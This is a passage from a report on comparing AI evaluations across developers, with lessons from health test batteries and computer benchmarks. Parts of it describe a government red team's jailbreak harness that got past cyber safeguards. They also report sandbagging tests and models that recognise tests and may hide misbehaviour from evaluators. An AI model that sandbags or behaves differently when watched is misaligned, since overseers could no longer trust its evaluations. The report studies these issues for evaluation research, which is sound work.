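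This distinction settles much of the argument. A regulator who asks whether Astra can master unfamiliar games should look at the 99.9% score, and one who wants to rank Astra against Opus 5 should start with the Standard harness. But OpenAI doesn't keep to the distinction very strictly. In May it suggested its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for coding tests, though Codex may well suit OpenAI's models best. In July it recommended that people who compare models rely on tests with its own production settings.

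The International Network holds that answers should always be scored the same way for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to find out what each model can do. That is a good rule for a shared suite, because a developer may have a good reason to use its own prompts but has no legitimate reason to use its own judge.

Tailoring also needs a restriction because a laboratory that adjusts its harness until its score on the suite stops rising has partly fitted the harness to those tasks. The International Network therefore recommends that evaluators tune on one part of the tasks and report results only on another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. For a suite of 200 tasks, that could leave 50 for reporting. At a success rate of 70%, the standard error would double from about 3.2 to 6.5 percentage points. The suite's maintainers could avoid this loss of precision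 by supplying separate tasks for tuning.

### Would it help to report both figures?

ARC Prize has decided to publish both results and clearly label the harness used for each, much as some computer benchmarks publish a "base" and a "peak" score. The gap between the two is useful to know, because when a model gains 37 points from its developer's own memory features, a small lead in the Standard harness is weak evidence of which model is more capable in use.

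People will quote whichever score they prefer. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, against Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. It suggests a gain of 92 points, but 37 of those points come from changing the harness. The gain within the Standard harness was 55 points, which is still a very large improvement.

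It also costs more. Astra's 12 runs cost about $359,000 at list prices, and a smaller company or a nonprofit evaluator might not be able to pay for a second set. One run in each harness at the maximum reasoning setting would have cost about $43,000 and still shown most of the gap. For a voluntary suite, the best compromise seems to be to require the common-harness figure from anyone who claims to have run the suite, and to let developers add a tailored-harness figure if they think the common harness puts their model at an unfair disadvantage.

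### Results with and without safeguards

Safeguards can lower a model's score without making it less capable. Suppose one model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine times out of ten, regardless of the task. It will score 6%, the same as a model that never refuses but can solve only 6% of the tasks. If someone bypasses the safeguards, the first model will solve ten times as many tasks as the second.

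Tests without safeguards show how much harm a model could do if its protections failed or someone stole it, while tests with safeguards show how likely the product is to help someone who tries to misuse it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, that companies have to report both. They looked at what developers had published about models from 2024 and early 2025 and found the reports hard to compare. OpenAI gave both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but didn't report how well the finished models resisted misuse. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. The researchers found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

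They also tested four models to show why one kind of result isn't enough. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Comparing knowledge alone would have made the two models look equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they knew less than o1, and comparing refusals alone would have hidden that difference. All four models are now old, and the test is useful for its method rather than its ranking.

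Reporting has improved since then, at least at OpenAI. It gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two versions of GPT-5.5, one close to the released version and one with fewer refusals. Switching off the content filters doesn't always prevent refusals, however. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without them and still got so many refusals on one set of tasks that its analysis was limited. SecureBio corrected the score for refusals, which requires guessing how the model would have done on tasks it didn't attempt.

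The result of a safeguard test also depends heavily on the attackers' skill, tools and time. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that inserted the same bypass at each step of a long session. A team with one hour, or one that only typed prompts by hand, might have reported that the safeguards held. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final ones because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. Two developers could compare their safeguards only if attackers of similar skill had a similar amount of time to test each. Even then, an attack that worked against one product might not suit the other.

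### When a model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that doesn't, even if the tester sets all the conditions above in the same way.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly. It told the model, in effect, that a high score could lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or hold back its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions on the main task correctly. However, the model's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples with this incentive, compared with 0% without it. In some samples, the reasoning specifically identified a sandbagging test.

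The 52% comes from a single task and doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour. Across Apollo's tests the share was 22.1%, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo meant the two versions of the task to differ in the incentive, but the incentive also revealed that the task was a test, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.5 was honest because it had no tendency to sandbag or because it recognised what Apollo was testing for.

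Comparisons between developers can mislead because models detect tests at different rates. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of cases in real use, but never when they detect a test. If one detects half of its tests and the other a tenth, the tests will show misbehavior rates of 5% and 9%. The first model will look almost twice as safe, although the two are equally safe in real use.

Evaluators can't correct for this by measuring how often a model notices it is being tested, because a model may notice without writing it down. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol that a fall in visible awareness could mean either less awareness or awareness that evaluators can't see. METR concluded from its own tests of that model that it could become more worried if later models show far fewer signs of bad behaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

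Some models' awareness of being tested already limits what evaluators can conclude. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Apollo said it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model was strongly aware of tests. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice asks for elicitation that minimises the risk of a model deceiving its testers, but this requirement doesn't give testers a method for doing so.

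Evaluators can at least ask to see the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5. A shared suite could require every developer to give evaluators the same access and to report the share of suspicious samples next to the score. If two models had very different shares, readers would know not to trust a comparison of their misalignment scores. Similar shares would be only mildly reassuring. Capability scores are probably less affected, because most models have no obvious reason to hide that they can do mathematics. Dangerous capabilities are an exception if a high score could delay a release.

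### The conditions a report has to state

The closest thing to official American guidance is AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to the institute's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network based its own document on the draft, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes its recommendations as consistent with both.

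Together with OpenAI's list from May, these documents suggest the following minimum. The last column applies it to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

| Item | What the report should state | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | whether the result is about capability, a comparison or safeguards | given for each harness |
| Model | exact version, provider, reasoning setting and temperature | model and six reasoning settings given |
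| Harness | prompts, memory, handling of long sessions, version of the code | two labelled harnesses, code public |
| Tools | what the model could use, including the internet | off by default |
| Budget | limits on tokens, time and steps, and the actual cost | cost given for every score |
| Attempts | number of runs and how they became one score | one run |
| Safeguards | which were active, and any attempts to get round them | not mentioned, and unlikely to matter for puzzle games |
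| Elicitation | settings tried, and whether the tester tuned on the scored tasks | not given |
| Validity | signs of test awareness, cheating, leaked tasks or refusals | partly covered, by comparing public and semi-private scores |
| Uncertainty | error range and known limits | no error range |
| Interests | the tester's ties to the developer | donors public, including AI companies |

The International Network's document supports most of these items. It mostly leaves agent tests to other guidance, so the rows on tools and budget rely more on OpenAI's list. The row on interests comes from the Canadian recommendations. Developers that test their own models have an obvious interest in the result, but they should still disclose whether they paid for any outside checks.

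None of this guidance prescribes a common harness. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), NIST's newer draft framework helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The maintainers of a shared suite would have to choose the fixed conditions themselves and keep them up to date.

Comparing results would also require a record of what testers actually did. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every one of Astra's published runs cost more than $17,000, so a reader who knew only the rule would underestimate the spending.

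## What happened to recommended test batteries in health research?

Health researchers have recommended common tests for more than forty years, usually without the power to require them. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a battery for detecting nerve damage that specified both the tests and how to give them, yet scores still differed between countries. Core outcome sets list what every trial of a disease should measure, but often don't specify how. For most of the sets that researchers have checked, few trials measure everything on the list.

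### Seven tests for nerve damage

Some solvents, metals and pesticides can damage the nervous system, and the damage may first show up as slower reactions or poorer memory. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had used about 250 different tests to look for such effects, which made their studies hard to compare. In 1983 the WHO and the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) convened a group of experts, who proposed the Neurobehavioral Core Test Battery for worldwide use. Anger, Liang and colleagues list its seven tests in *Lessons learned* (2000).

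| Test | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Simple Reaction Time | presses a button as soon as a signal appears |
| Benton visual memory | looks at a figure, then picks it out from several |
| Santa Ana dexterity | turns pegs in a board as fast as possible |
| Digit Symbol | fills in the symbol that goes with each digit, using a key |
| Digit Span | repeats strings of digits from memory |
| Pursuit Aiming | puts pencil dots inside small circles |
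| Profile of Mood States | rates words that describe moods |

An examiner gives the tests to one person at a time. According to McCauley, Anger and colleagues (2006), in *Studying Health Outcomes in Farmworker Populations Exposed to Pesticides*, examiners need extensive training so that they treat every participant the same way. McCauley and colleagues recommend checking examiners periodically during a study, using a list that covers the protocol, the forms and how the examiner deals with participants. People also improve with practice when they repeat the tests. Children of migrant farmworkers did significantly better in their second session than in their first, but hardly any better in their third, so researchers who want to measure the effect of a later exposure can use the second session as the baseline.

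Examiners need repeated training. Anger and colleagues report that trained examiners drift away from the procedure, and that Pursuit Aiming is very difficult to score reliably. Two examiners might well disagree about how to score a dot on the edge of a circle. Later batteries run on computers, so one examiner can supervise ten adults at once if the adults have some high school education. McCauley and colleagues say that these examiners need training too.

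*Principles and Practices of Neurodevelopmental Assessment in Children*, which draws on the experience of American research centres, recommends that each site ideally use a single examiner who doesn't know which children were exposed. This keeps the examiner's influence the same for every child at a site, though it can still differ between sites.

### The trial in ten countries

To test whether the battery worked in different cultures, Amador, Anger and colleagues (1993) collected results from more than 2,300 men and women in ten countries in Europe, Asia, and North and Central America. The participants were 16 to 65 years old and had no contact with chemicals at work. Their paper, *Comparison of Performance from Three Continents on the WHO-Recommended Neurobehavioral Core Test Battery*, reports very similar results across a broad range of countries on Simple Reaction Time and the Benton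 test. Results on Santa Ana, Digit Symbol, Digit Span and Pursuit Aiming varied more between countries.

Amador and colleagues judged the battery usable for a range of cultures as long as researchers planned their comparisons within a country. Suppose that on one test, workers in country A average 50 points if unexposed to chemicals and 46 if exposed, while in country B the averages are 60 and 56. Both studies find a loss of 4 points, and both may be right. Someone who compared only the two exposed groups would wrongly conclude that the chemicals did far more harm in country A. Subtracting within each country removes anything that affects both of its groups equally, such as a clumsy translation or a strict examiner.

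The trial couldn't separate the effect of a country from that of its examiners, because no common group of people served as an anchor.

Comparisons within a country can also mislead if one group has had more schooling than the other. Amador and colleagues therefore required researchers to match the groups on education or adjust for it in the analysis. In one country, men with very little education scored so low that the battery might not detect nerve damage in people like them. If unexposed people already score near the bottom of a test, exposure can't lower their scores much further. In 1993 the battery seemed suitable for people with 8 to 12 years of schooling. By 2000 Anger and colleagues considered it effective for those with 12 years or more and unreliable for those with less than 9. This seriously limits its use in testing for the effects of pesticide exposure, since many farmworkers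 left school earlier.

Anger and colleagues also found that the mood questionnaire was very sensitive to toxic exposure in several countries, but that culture affected it more than it affected any other test in the battery. Dropping the questionnaire would have made scores more comparable but left the battery less able to detect the effects of exposure.

A later account by McCauley and colleagues, who include one of the trial's authors, makes what appears to be the same trial sound more successful. They call results on all six performance tests "remarkably similar" across the nine countries with similar levels of education. Their account leaves out the tenth country, which may justify part of the stronger claim, but the original abstract describes only two of the tests as very similar.

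McCauley and colleagues make a good case that studies can support each other without comparable scores. Investigators working in different languages and cultures have repeatedly found that a given chemical harms similar mental functions. For pesticides, however, the affected tests differed from study to study, and some studies found no effect.

### Different tests under the same name

Anger and colleagues draw on 94 studies that used the battery. Of these, 63 came from China, 13 from Korea, 11 from Poland and only 3 from the United States, although an American agency had helped to create the battery. The 94 are the ones speakers reviewed at a 1999 symposium, so they don't show what share of eligible studies used it. Nobody seems to have counted the eligible studies that didn't.

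Researchers have sometimes used all of the battery and sometimes only parts of it, and have also changed individual tests. Anger and colleagues mention a "Milan modification" of Digit Symbol, and report in a single finding that the original or the modified version was highly sensitive to toxic exposure.

A more recent study changed which tests were in the battery. In *Association between pesticide exposure and neurobehavioral performance of agricultural workers* (2022), Tiwari, Sapkota and colleagues tested 100 men in Nepal and described the WHO battery as four tests: Digit Span, Digit Symbol, Pursuit Aiming and Trail Making, in which people connect numbered circles in order. Trail Making isn't one of the original seven, and the list omits Simple Reaction Time and the Benton test, the only two that had given very similar results across countries.

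The men took the four tests in a fixed order within 10 minutes. Tiwari and colleagues classed a man as abnormal if he scored below 40 on any of them, and 54% of the men were abnormal. That percentage depends on the number of tests. On a common scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about 16% of healthy people score below 40 on a given test. If the study used that scale and the tests were independent, about half of healthy people would count as abnormal with four tests, and about 65% with six. Real test results are correlated, so the true shares would be lower, but they would still rise with each test added.

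The study had no unexposed group, so it can't show how much of the 54% comes from pesticides. Comparing the men with each other is more informative, because they all took the same tests. Of those who sprayed once or twice a month, 40% had abnormal results, compared with 8 of the 9 men who sprayed more than six times. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the men could explain part of that gap.

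A reader who trusted the name "WHO Neurobehavioral Core Test Battery" could easily compare the Nepalese results with Chinese or Polish ones that came from different tests, although one study doesn't show that such changes to a battery are common. The maintainers of an AI suite could make such comparisons less likely by reserving the suite's name for complete runs of a numbered version.

### How many trials use core outcome sets?

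Clinical trials had a similar problem on a larger scale. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials that used 2,194 different measurement scales. In a review of cancer trials, more than 25,000 outcomes (the things a trial measures to judge a treatment, such as pain or survival) appeared only once or twice. When trials of the same disease measure different outcomes, doctors can't combine their results or tell which treatment works best.

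A core outcome set is a list of outcomes that researchers, ideally together with patients and doctors, agree every trial of a disease should measure and report. The list is a minimum, so a trial can add other outcomes. A fixed list makes it easier to notice when a trial has left out a result, deliberately or not. The COMET Initiative supports the development of these sets and keeps a public database of them.

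In *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely across different areas of health*, Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021) searched the papers that had cited any of 337 published core outcome sets for studies of how many trials follow them. They found 26 such studies, which covered only 17 of the sets (5%). Just over half of the studies dealt with rheumatology, and none dealt with cancer, which has more sets than any other field.

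| Condition and period | Trials | Measured the full set | Measured each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis, 2002–2016 | 143 | 81% | not reported |
| Psoriatic arthritis, 2010–2015 | 22 | 59% | 77–100% |
| Hip or knee osteoarthritis, 1997–2017 | 382 | 45% | 48–95% |
| Osteoarthritis, 2012–2017 | 334 | 14% | 17–97% |
| Burning mouth syndrome, 1994–2017 | 36 | 11% | 22–100% |
| Chronic gout, up to 2013 | 30 | 0% | 0–80% |
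| Opioids for chronic pain, up to 2012 | 156 | not reported | 7–99% |

Reported full uptake ranged from 0% for chronic gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. The 82% comes from a study of 50 trials that included only trials with at least one patient-reported outcome, which probably raised the figure. But two larger studies without that restriction also found uptake of just over 80%, so the high level for rheumatoid arthritis seems real. Of the 11 sets with a figure for full uptake, 8 had at least one study in which at most 20% of the trials or reviews covered the whole set.

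The two osteoarthritis rows refer to the same core outcome set. Their figures, 45% and 14%, presumably differ because the two studies covered different trials and may have assessed them differently. Uptake figures are therefore not fully comparable either.

Hughes and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a set and its uptake. A single-outcome set for people with spinal cord injuries had an uptake of only 3%. The set with the highest uptake has seven outcomes, plus an eighth for long trials. Shortening an AI suite would make it cheaper to run, but this evidence suggests that shortening it might not be enough on its own to make developers use it.

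Full uptake is a demanding standard. If trials measured each of six outcomes 90% of the time, independently, only 53% would measure all six. Partial uptake still allows some comparisons. Of the opioid trials, 99% measured pain, so nearly all could be compared on that outcome. Only 7%, or about 11 trials, measured how well patients got on with other people, so patients would have found little evidence of how the drugs affected family life.

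### Why did trials adopt the arthritis set?

The rheumatoid arthritis set began when two researchers compared European and North American trials and noticed that they measured different outcomes. After a conference in 1992, the WHO and the International League of Associations for Rheumatology ratified a set of seven outcomes in 1994. These are tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical disability, the doctor's overall assessment, the patient's overall assessment, and blood markers of inflammation. Trials that last a year or more should also include X-rays of the joints.

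Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, checked 350 trials from published reviews. For trials shorter than a year, the numbers that measured all seven outcomes were:

| Treatment | Published up to 1994 | Published from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-modifying drugs | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Symptom-modifying drugs | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
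| Biologics (a newer class of drugs) | no trials | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Alternative therapies | 2 of 13 (15%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Rehabilitation | 0 of 47 (0%) | 1 of 27 (4%) |

From 1990 onwards, the average trial reported six or seven clinical outcomes, with little change over time, so the rise in uptake isn't a side effect of trials measuring more of everything. Uptake was lower in trials that lasted a year or more (9 of 17 for disease-modifying drugs), because some of them didn't take the X-rays. Researchers said the cost of taking and reading X-rays was one reason.

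Drug regulators may explain much of the rise. The US Food and Drug Administration first issued guidance on arthritis trials in 1996, the European Medicines Agency adopted its own in 1998, and full uptake started to climb shortly afterwards. Consistent with this, Hughes and colleagues report that more than 80% of the trials in a 2017 update had commercial funding, and that industry-funded trials in a 2019 update were more likely to measure the set. Companies seeking drug approval have good reason to measure what the regulator asks for. Researchers who test rehabilitation exercises usually don't need such approval, and their uptake barely moved.

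But Kirkham and colleagues point out that the organisations involved in ratifying the set also informed the regulators' guidance, so agreement among rheumatologists could have produced both the guidance and the rise in uptake. Uptake also rose from 15% to 88% in trials of alternative therapies, whose researchers had less reason to satisfy a drug regulator, although this is weak evidence because it rests on only eight later trials. Many people who led non-drug trials were not rheumatologists and may never have heard of the set, which could also explain the rehabilitation figure.

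The osteoarthritis set is a reason not to rely on endorsement alone. Its full uptake was 45% in the larger study and fell over time. Hughes and colleagues note that regulators' recommendations on osteoarthritis were inconsistent, which may have reduced uptake. Uptake of the psoriatic arthritis set rose from 24% to 59% between two studies of about 20 trials each, which would be a large increase if it held up in more trials.

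Regulators did not choose at random which sets to endorse, so these comparisons cannot settle how much endorsement matters. Endorsement probably raised uptake among companies that needed approval for their drugs, but it would probably have worked less well if the field had not already agreed on a set. The arthritis case is poor evidence for what a recommendation can do by itself, because a regulator that can refuse to approve a product has much more influence than a committee that publishes advice.

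The set's success also made it hard to change. Patients identified fatigue as a major outcome at a 2002 conference, and the group that had started the set later recommended measuring it. By 2013 neither the American nor the European professional organisation had ratified the addition. Only 4 of the 19 trials published since 2007 in Kirkham and colleagues' sample reported fatigue.

### Why trialists didn't comply

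Most researchers who didn't report the full arthritis set didn't know it existed. Kirkham and colleagues emailed researchers who had led drug trials after the set came out, and half of the people they reached replied. Of the 13 who hadn't reported the full set, 9 had been unaware of it when they designed their trial. Two of the others had run trials mainly about safety, one had measured everything but forgot to report one outcome, and one had designed the trial before the set was published. All 13 said they would consider using it in future. People who had no intention of using the set may have been less likely to reply, so the replies probably overstate how willing researchers are to use it.

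Awareness mattered among those who complied. Of the 25 respondents who had reported the full set, 24 had known about it at the design stage, and 21 of those 24 said it had directly influenced their choice.

In the studies that Hughes and colleagues reviewed, the suggested reasons for low uptake again include lack of awareness. Others are the lack of agreed measuring instruments, patients' small role in choosing the outcomes and, in some studies, cost or the burden on patients. These reasons are mostly guesses by the people who measured uptake, since only one study had asked trialists directly.

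If the main problem is that researchers don't know about the sets, telling them should help. In January 2012 Britain's National Institute for Health Research updated the guidance for one of its main funding programmes. It recommended that applicants look in the COMET database for an established core outcome set and include it unless they had a good reason not to. Hughes, Kirkham and colleagues (2019) examined all 95 researcher-led applications from the next four years in *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation to consider core outcome sets*.

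Only 9 applicants (10%) wrote that they had searched the database, and another 9 mentioned core outcome sets but not the database. Forty-seven applicants completed a survey, which revealed searches that the forms didn't mention. In all, at least 36 of the 95 applicants (38%) had looked for a set somewhere. A completed set existed for 24 of the applications, and 7 of these (29%) included it.

All 47 survey respondents said they had consulted the guidance, so the recommendation had reached even the 11 who hadn't searched for a core outcome set. Many applicants had chosen their outcomes in other reasonable ways. Of the 58 applications that explained the choice without mentioning core outcome sets, 31 cited the opinions of patients or the public and 22 cited earlier trials. One applicant found a relevant set but preferred to rely on the team's own experience. Two others reported finding no set,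 although one existed.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that a funder can have an effect, but they had no applications from before 2012 to compare with, so the 29% may be no higher than it would have been without the recommendation. They suggest stronger steps, such as a checklist in which applicants state where they searched, or a search by a member of the funding board. A Belgian funder already puts the recommendation in its application form. The British funder's wording would have supported refusing money to applicants who gave no reason for leaving out a set, but nobody was systematically checking.

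### Measuring the same outcome in different ways

Even when uptake is high, trial results may not be comparable. Kirkham and colleagues counted an outcome as measured if the trial used any of a broad range of accepted instruments, and found that the choice of instrument still varied after the set came out. The 85% for disease-modifying drugs is therefore the share of trials that covered the agreed outcomes, not the share whose results could be compared directly.

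*The COMET Handbook* lists four things that a full description of an outcome has to specify. For anxiety, these could be:

| Part of the description | Example |
|---|---|
| What to measure | anxiety |
| How to measure it | the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale |
| What to record for each person | change from the start of the trial to a set date |
| How to summarise the group | share of people whose score fell by more than half |

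A core outcome set typically begins with the top row of the table, and its developers choose instruments later. Two trials could both comply with the set and still differ in the other three rows. Suppose that in each trial, half the patients improve by 60% and the other half by 20%. One trial reports an average improvement of 40%, and the other reports that 50% of patients improved by more than half. The two treatments did equally well, but a reader couldn't tell that from the published figures.

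It makes sense to choose what to measure before choosing how, because people can often agree that pain matters before they agree on a scale for it. But failing to choose how to measure it can reduce uptake as well as comparability. Four of the studies in the 2021 review mention missing or disputed instruments as a barrier. An agreement among AI developers to "test for cyber risk" would cover only the top row. Even an agreement to use Cybench would not settle how many attempts to allow or how to average them.

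Variation in method matters less in randomised trials than in AI developers' evaluations, because each trial contains its own comparison. The same staff measure treated and untreated patients with the same instrument, so a scale that reads too high affects both groups. Researchers who combine trials can then compare the differences between groups instead of the raw scores. An AI developer's score has no such comparison unless the developer also tests an anchor model.

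### How trialists differ from AI developers

Most researchers who used the WHO battery or ran rehabilitation trials had nothing to sell. They might have wanted an interesting result, but they gained little if workers in their country scored higher than workers elsewhere. AI developers advertise their scores next to their rivals' scores, and higher scores can bring in customers. So even though many academics adopted a set once they knew about it, competing companies might not.

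Drug companies resemble AI developers more closely because they sell competing products, and they were more willing to use the arthritis set. But a drug company usually has to satisfy a regulator, who can refuse approval, that its trial shows the drug works better than a placebo or an existing treatment. It doesn't normally have to beat every rival's published result on the same scale. No regulator in the European Union or the United States yet uses a common set of results to decide whether a general-purpose AI model may go on sale.

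The barriers also differ. Many of the thousands of trialists had never heard of the recommended set of outcomes for their disease. Only about a dozen companies build the leading AI models, and their staff know the main benchmarks well, so publicity would probably achieve less than it did in medicine. Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a published test, whereas patients can't prepare for an outcome such as swollen joints.

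Health measures can also stay useful for longer than AI tests. About 15 years after the arthritis set was published, 60% to 70% of trials were measuring all of it, and it was still useful because the disease and its symptoms hadn't changed. An AI test can become too easy within a year, as SWE-bench Verified did.

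## How comparable were voluntary tests of computers and cars?

Unlike most health researchers, computer and car makers have products to sell. Still, four testing schemes, none required by law, produce results that buyers can compare to some extent. In three of them, companies test their own products under strict rules: SPEC for processors, the TPC for databases and MLPerf for AI hardware. In the fourth, Euro NCAP, independent laboratories crash-test the cars.

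### SPEC: the same settings for every program

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is an industry group that publishes tests of how fast computers do heavy calculations. The 2026 edition of its processor benchmark contains 52 programs in four suites. A company gets the programs as source code and turns them into runnable software with a compiler of its choice. SPEC's tools then time each program and compare the result with the time on a reference machine from 2018. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios (for ten programs, the tenth root of their product). The company may run each program three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower time, so it can't just report the fastest run.

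Compilers have many settings, and the best ones differ from program to program. SPEC therefore has two kinds of result. For a "base" result, the company must use the same settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, apart from approved exceptions needed to make a program work. For a "peak" result, it may tune the settings for each program and let the compiler use information from a trial run. Companies that publish must include the base result, but the peak result is optional, so readers always have at least one figure produced under the stricter rules.

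Base isn't quite a common harness, because each company still picks its own compiler and settings. SPEC only stops it from changing them from one program to the next. The score therefore measures the whole system, including the compiler, and SPEC lets a company publish a result only for the system it tested. To find out which of two chips is faster, a buyer has to look for results from systems with similar memory and software.

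SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that the tester is honest. It encourages companies to submit results to a committee for review before publication on its website. Companies may publish results elsewhere without review, but they must still follow the rules or write "est." or "estimated" next to each number. If a company publishes an unmarked result, any SPEC member can request the raw files. The company must make these files available to interested members within 10 working days, and they then count as public information.

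SPEC gives an example of how rivals could use this right. Company A claims a score of 1,000, and its files show that it needed 50 chips. Company B is then free to advertise that it scored 999 with 25 chips. Company A may have broken no rule, but its headline score left out the number of chips, which buyers would want to know.

### What happened to more than 2,600 Intel results

In February 2024 SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 SPEC CPU 2017 results, mostly for one generation of Intel server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. SPEC had ruled that an Intel compiler sped up one test program by using prior knowledge of its code and data, a method that had little use elsewhere, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). SPEC said it would no longer publish results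 that relied on the method, but it left the old ones in its database "for historical reference".

The program was one of ten in the suite ServeTheHome looked at, so the outlet expected a fairly small effect on overall scores. If the compiler had doubled the speed of that program, the overall score would have risen by about 7% (a factor of 2^(1/10)). That is small compared with the difference between an old server and a new one, but it could reverse the order of two close competitors. It would also have favoured Intel, since companies are unlikely to use Intel's compiler for AMD's chips.

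These results had passed review before publication. Reviewers could see which compiler a company had used, but presumably not what the compiler was doing to one program. The affected compiler versions seem to date from 2022, so some results may have stood for more than a year. The warnings also applied to results from server makers such as Dell, which had used Intel's compiler to test their own machines and may not have known about the problem.

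SPEC's rules for 2026 define such a method, called a "benchmark special", in more detail. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of 10 runs with the method on and the median of 10 with it off. If there is also proof that the method depends on information from the benchmark itself, the committee must weigh less objective signs. An AI suite could apply the same test to harnesses. For example, a developer that added a memory feature would have to show that it also helped on tasks not written for the suite.

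### The TPC: disclosure first, then auditors

In the 1980s, companies that sold database systems competed over how many transactions, such as cash withdrawals, their systems could process per second. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), the TPC's own history, describes the two tests they used. TP1, which came from IBM, left out the network and the pauses while customers press buttons, which inflated scores. In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a better test, DebitCredit. It included the network and users, required 95% of transactions to finish in under a second, and asked sellers to state the full cost of the system, including five years of maintenance.

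DebitCredit was a better test, but it didn't improve sellers' claims. Sellers often dropped the requirements that lowered their scores and still advertised the results as DebitCredit, and nobody had the authority to stop them. In August 1988 Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). AI benchmarks today are in some ways closer to DebitCredit than to the TPC's tests, because many are well designed but have no owner who checks how developers use them.

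The TPC's first benchmark came out in 1989 and required a full disclosure report with every result. The TPC's current policies (TPC 2024) require the report and its supporting files to describe the test in enough detail for another member to recreate the result. For the main class of benchmarks, the report includes source code, configuration files and prices. Rivals may copy the report's code and tuning for their own TPC tests. This should reduce the laboratory effect, since a company that scored badly only because it didn't know a technique can copy it and test again.

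Publishing the details led to complaints from rivals, and at first the TPC had no way to settle them. It spent 1990 and 1991 setting up a procedure in which a technical board investigates a challenge and the full council votes on it. In April 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software just to raise its score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley concedes that Oracle had some justification. The TPC never decided whether the accusation was true. That September it banned options of this kind, known as benchmark specials, with effect from June 1994, and Oracle had withdrawn all its results by October 1994.

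The TPC also began to require an audit before publication, because withdrawing a bad result doesn't undo the advertising. Auditors must be certified by the TPC, usually after an exam and an apprenticeship, and the council can revoke the certification. The company being audited chooses its auditor from a list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. That gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, but rivals then have at least 60 days to challenge the result. For a lighter class of benchmarks, which use software supplied by the TPC, a board of at least three people can approve a result instead of an auditor.

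If the council finds that a result doesn't comply, the TPC withdraws it and the company has to stop using it in advertising. For a major violation of its policies, such as misleading publicity, the TPC can fine a member $500 to $2,000, or up to $10,000 if the member had a major fair-use violation in the previous four years. These fines are very small for companies that, according to Shanley, spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars running the benchmarks, so the threat of a press release or expulsion probably matters more.

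Results from different years weren't comparable, even on a well-policed test. The best score on the first TPC benchmark rose about 111-fold, from 33 transactions per second to 3,692. Shanley doubts that real systems improved that much. Companies had hardly tuned their systems for the first tests, and they later learned from each other how to run the benchmark well. So although the test stayed the same, part of the apparent progress came from better elicitation.

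### MLPerf: the same model on different machines

MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak test discussed earlier, publishes MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train or run AI models. Unlike an AI evaluation suite, which ideally varies only the model, MLPerf keeps the model the same and compares machines.

According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, companies in the benchmarks' closed division must use the same model as the reference version, so that their systems can be compared "apples-to-apples". In the open division, they may use a different model or retrain it. If a company replaces the reference model with one that needs half the computation, its machine may look twice as fast as a rival's identical machine. The open result may still interest a customer who wants a fast system and doesn't care which model it runs, but it doesn't show which hardware is better.

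MLPerf also has separate categories for products that customers can already buy or rent, products due soon, and experimental products. Without these categories, a company could beat a rival's current product with a prototype that it might never sell.

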